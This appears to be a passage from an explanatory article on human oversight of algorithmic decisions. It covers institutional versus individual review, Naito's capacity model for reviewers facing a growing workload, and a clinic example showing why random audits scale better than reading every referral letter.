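Green warns that oversight rules can have this effect by moving the blame from the agencies and companies that chose an algorithm to the staff who work with it. Naito mentions Madeleine Elish's term for a person in this position, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In the clinic, responsibility for the unread letters should lie with whoever approved the program, set the query budget and decided how many letters to audit.

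Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with *institutional oversight*. A government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Walter likewise recommends relying on human monitors only for uses where evidence shows that they prevent harm. Governments have not generally taken this advice. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

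### When there is more to review than people can read

Even good reviewers can run out of time. Naito's model compares the work that needs review with the time available. If $V$ is the number of items, $L$ the time each one needs and $C$ the reviewers' total time, proper review is possible only if

$$V\times L\le C.$$

A workload that grows by a fixed percentage each year eventually exceeds a capacity that grows by a fixed amount. If the workload grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the workload has a larger effect, so Naito proposes limits on how much material institutions accept for review.

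The model is theoretical, and its conclusion depends on the growth rates. The problem would not arise if better tools increased reviewers' speed as fast as the workload grew. In some fields, however, the workload is growing very quickly. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff from the argument because the number of patients limits the workload. The clinic is in a similar position unless AI makes referral letters so easy to write that doctors send many more of them.

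A fixed query budget can hide this problem. The specialist always reads 100 letters a week, so no backlog appears, but the share of letters that a person reads falls. If the clinic's post grew by 30% a year, it would receive about 3,700 letters a week after five years, and the specialist would read 2.7% of them instead of 10%. With the same 1% error rate, wrong decisions among the unread letters would rise from 9 a week to 36.

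Audits scale better than case-by-case review because the number needed to detect a given error rate hardly depends on how many decisions the program makes. For example, 300 random audits would be about as likely to reveal a 1% error rate among 3,700 letters as among 1,000. The overseer can learn from audits that the program needs correcting, but someone would still have to read all the letters to find every patient it has already put on the wrong list.
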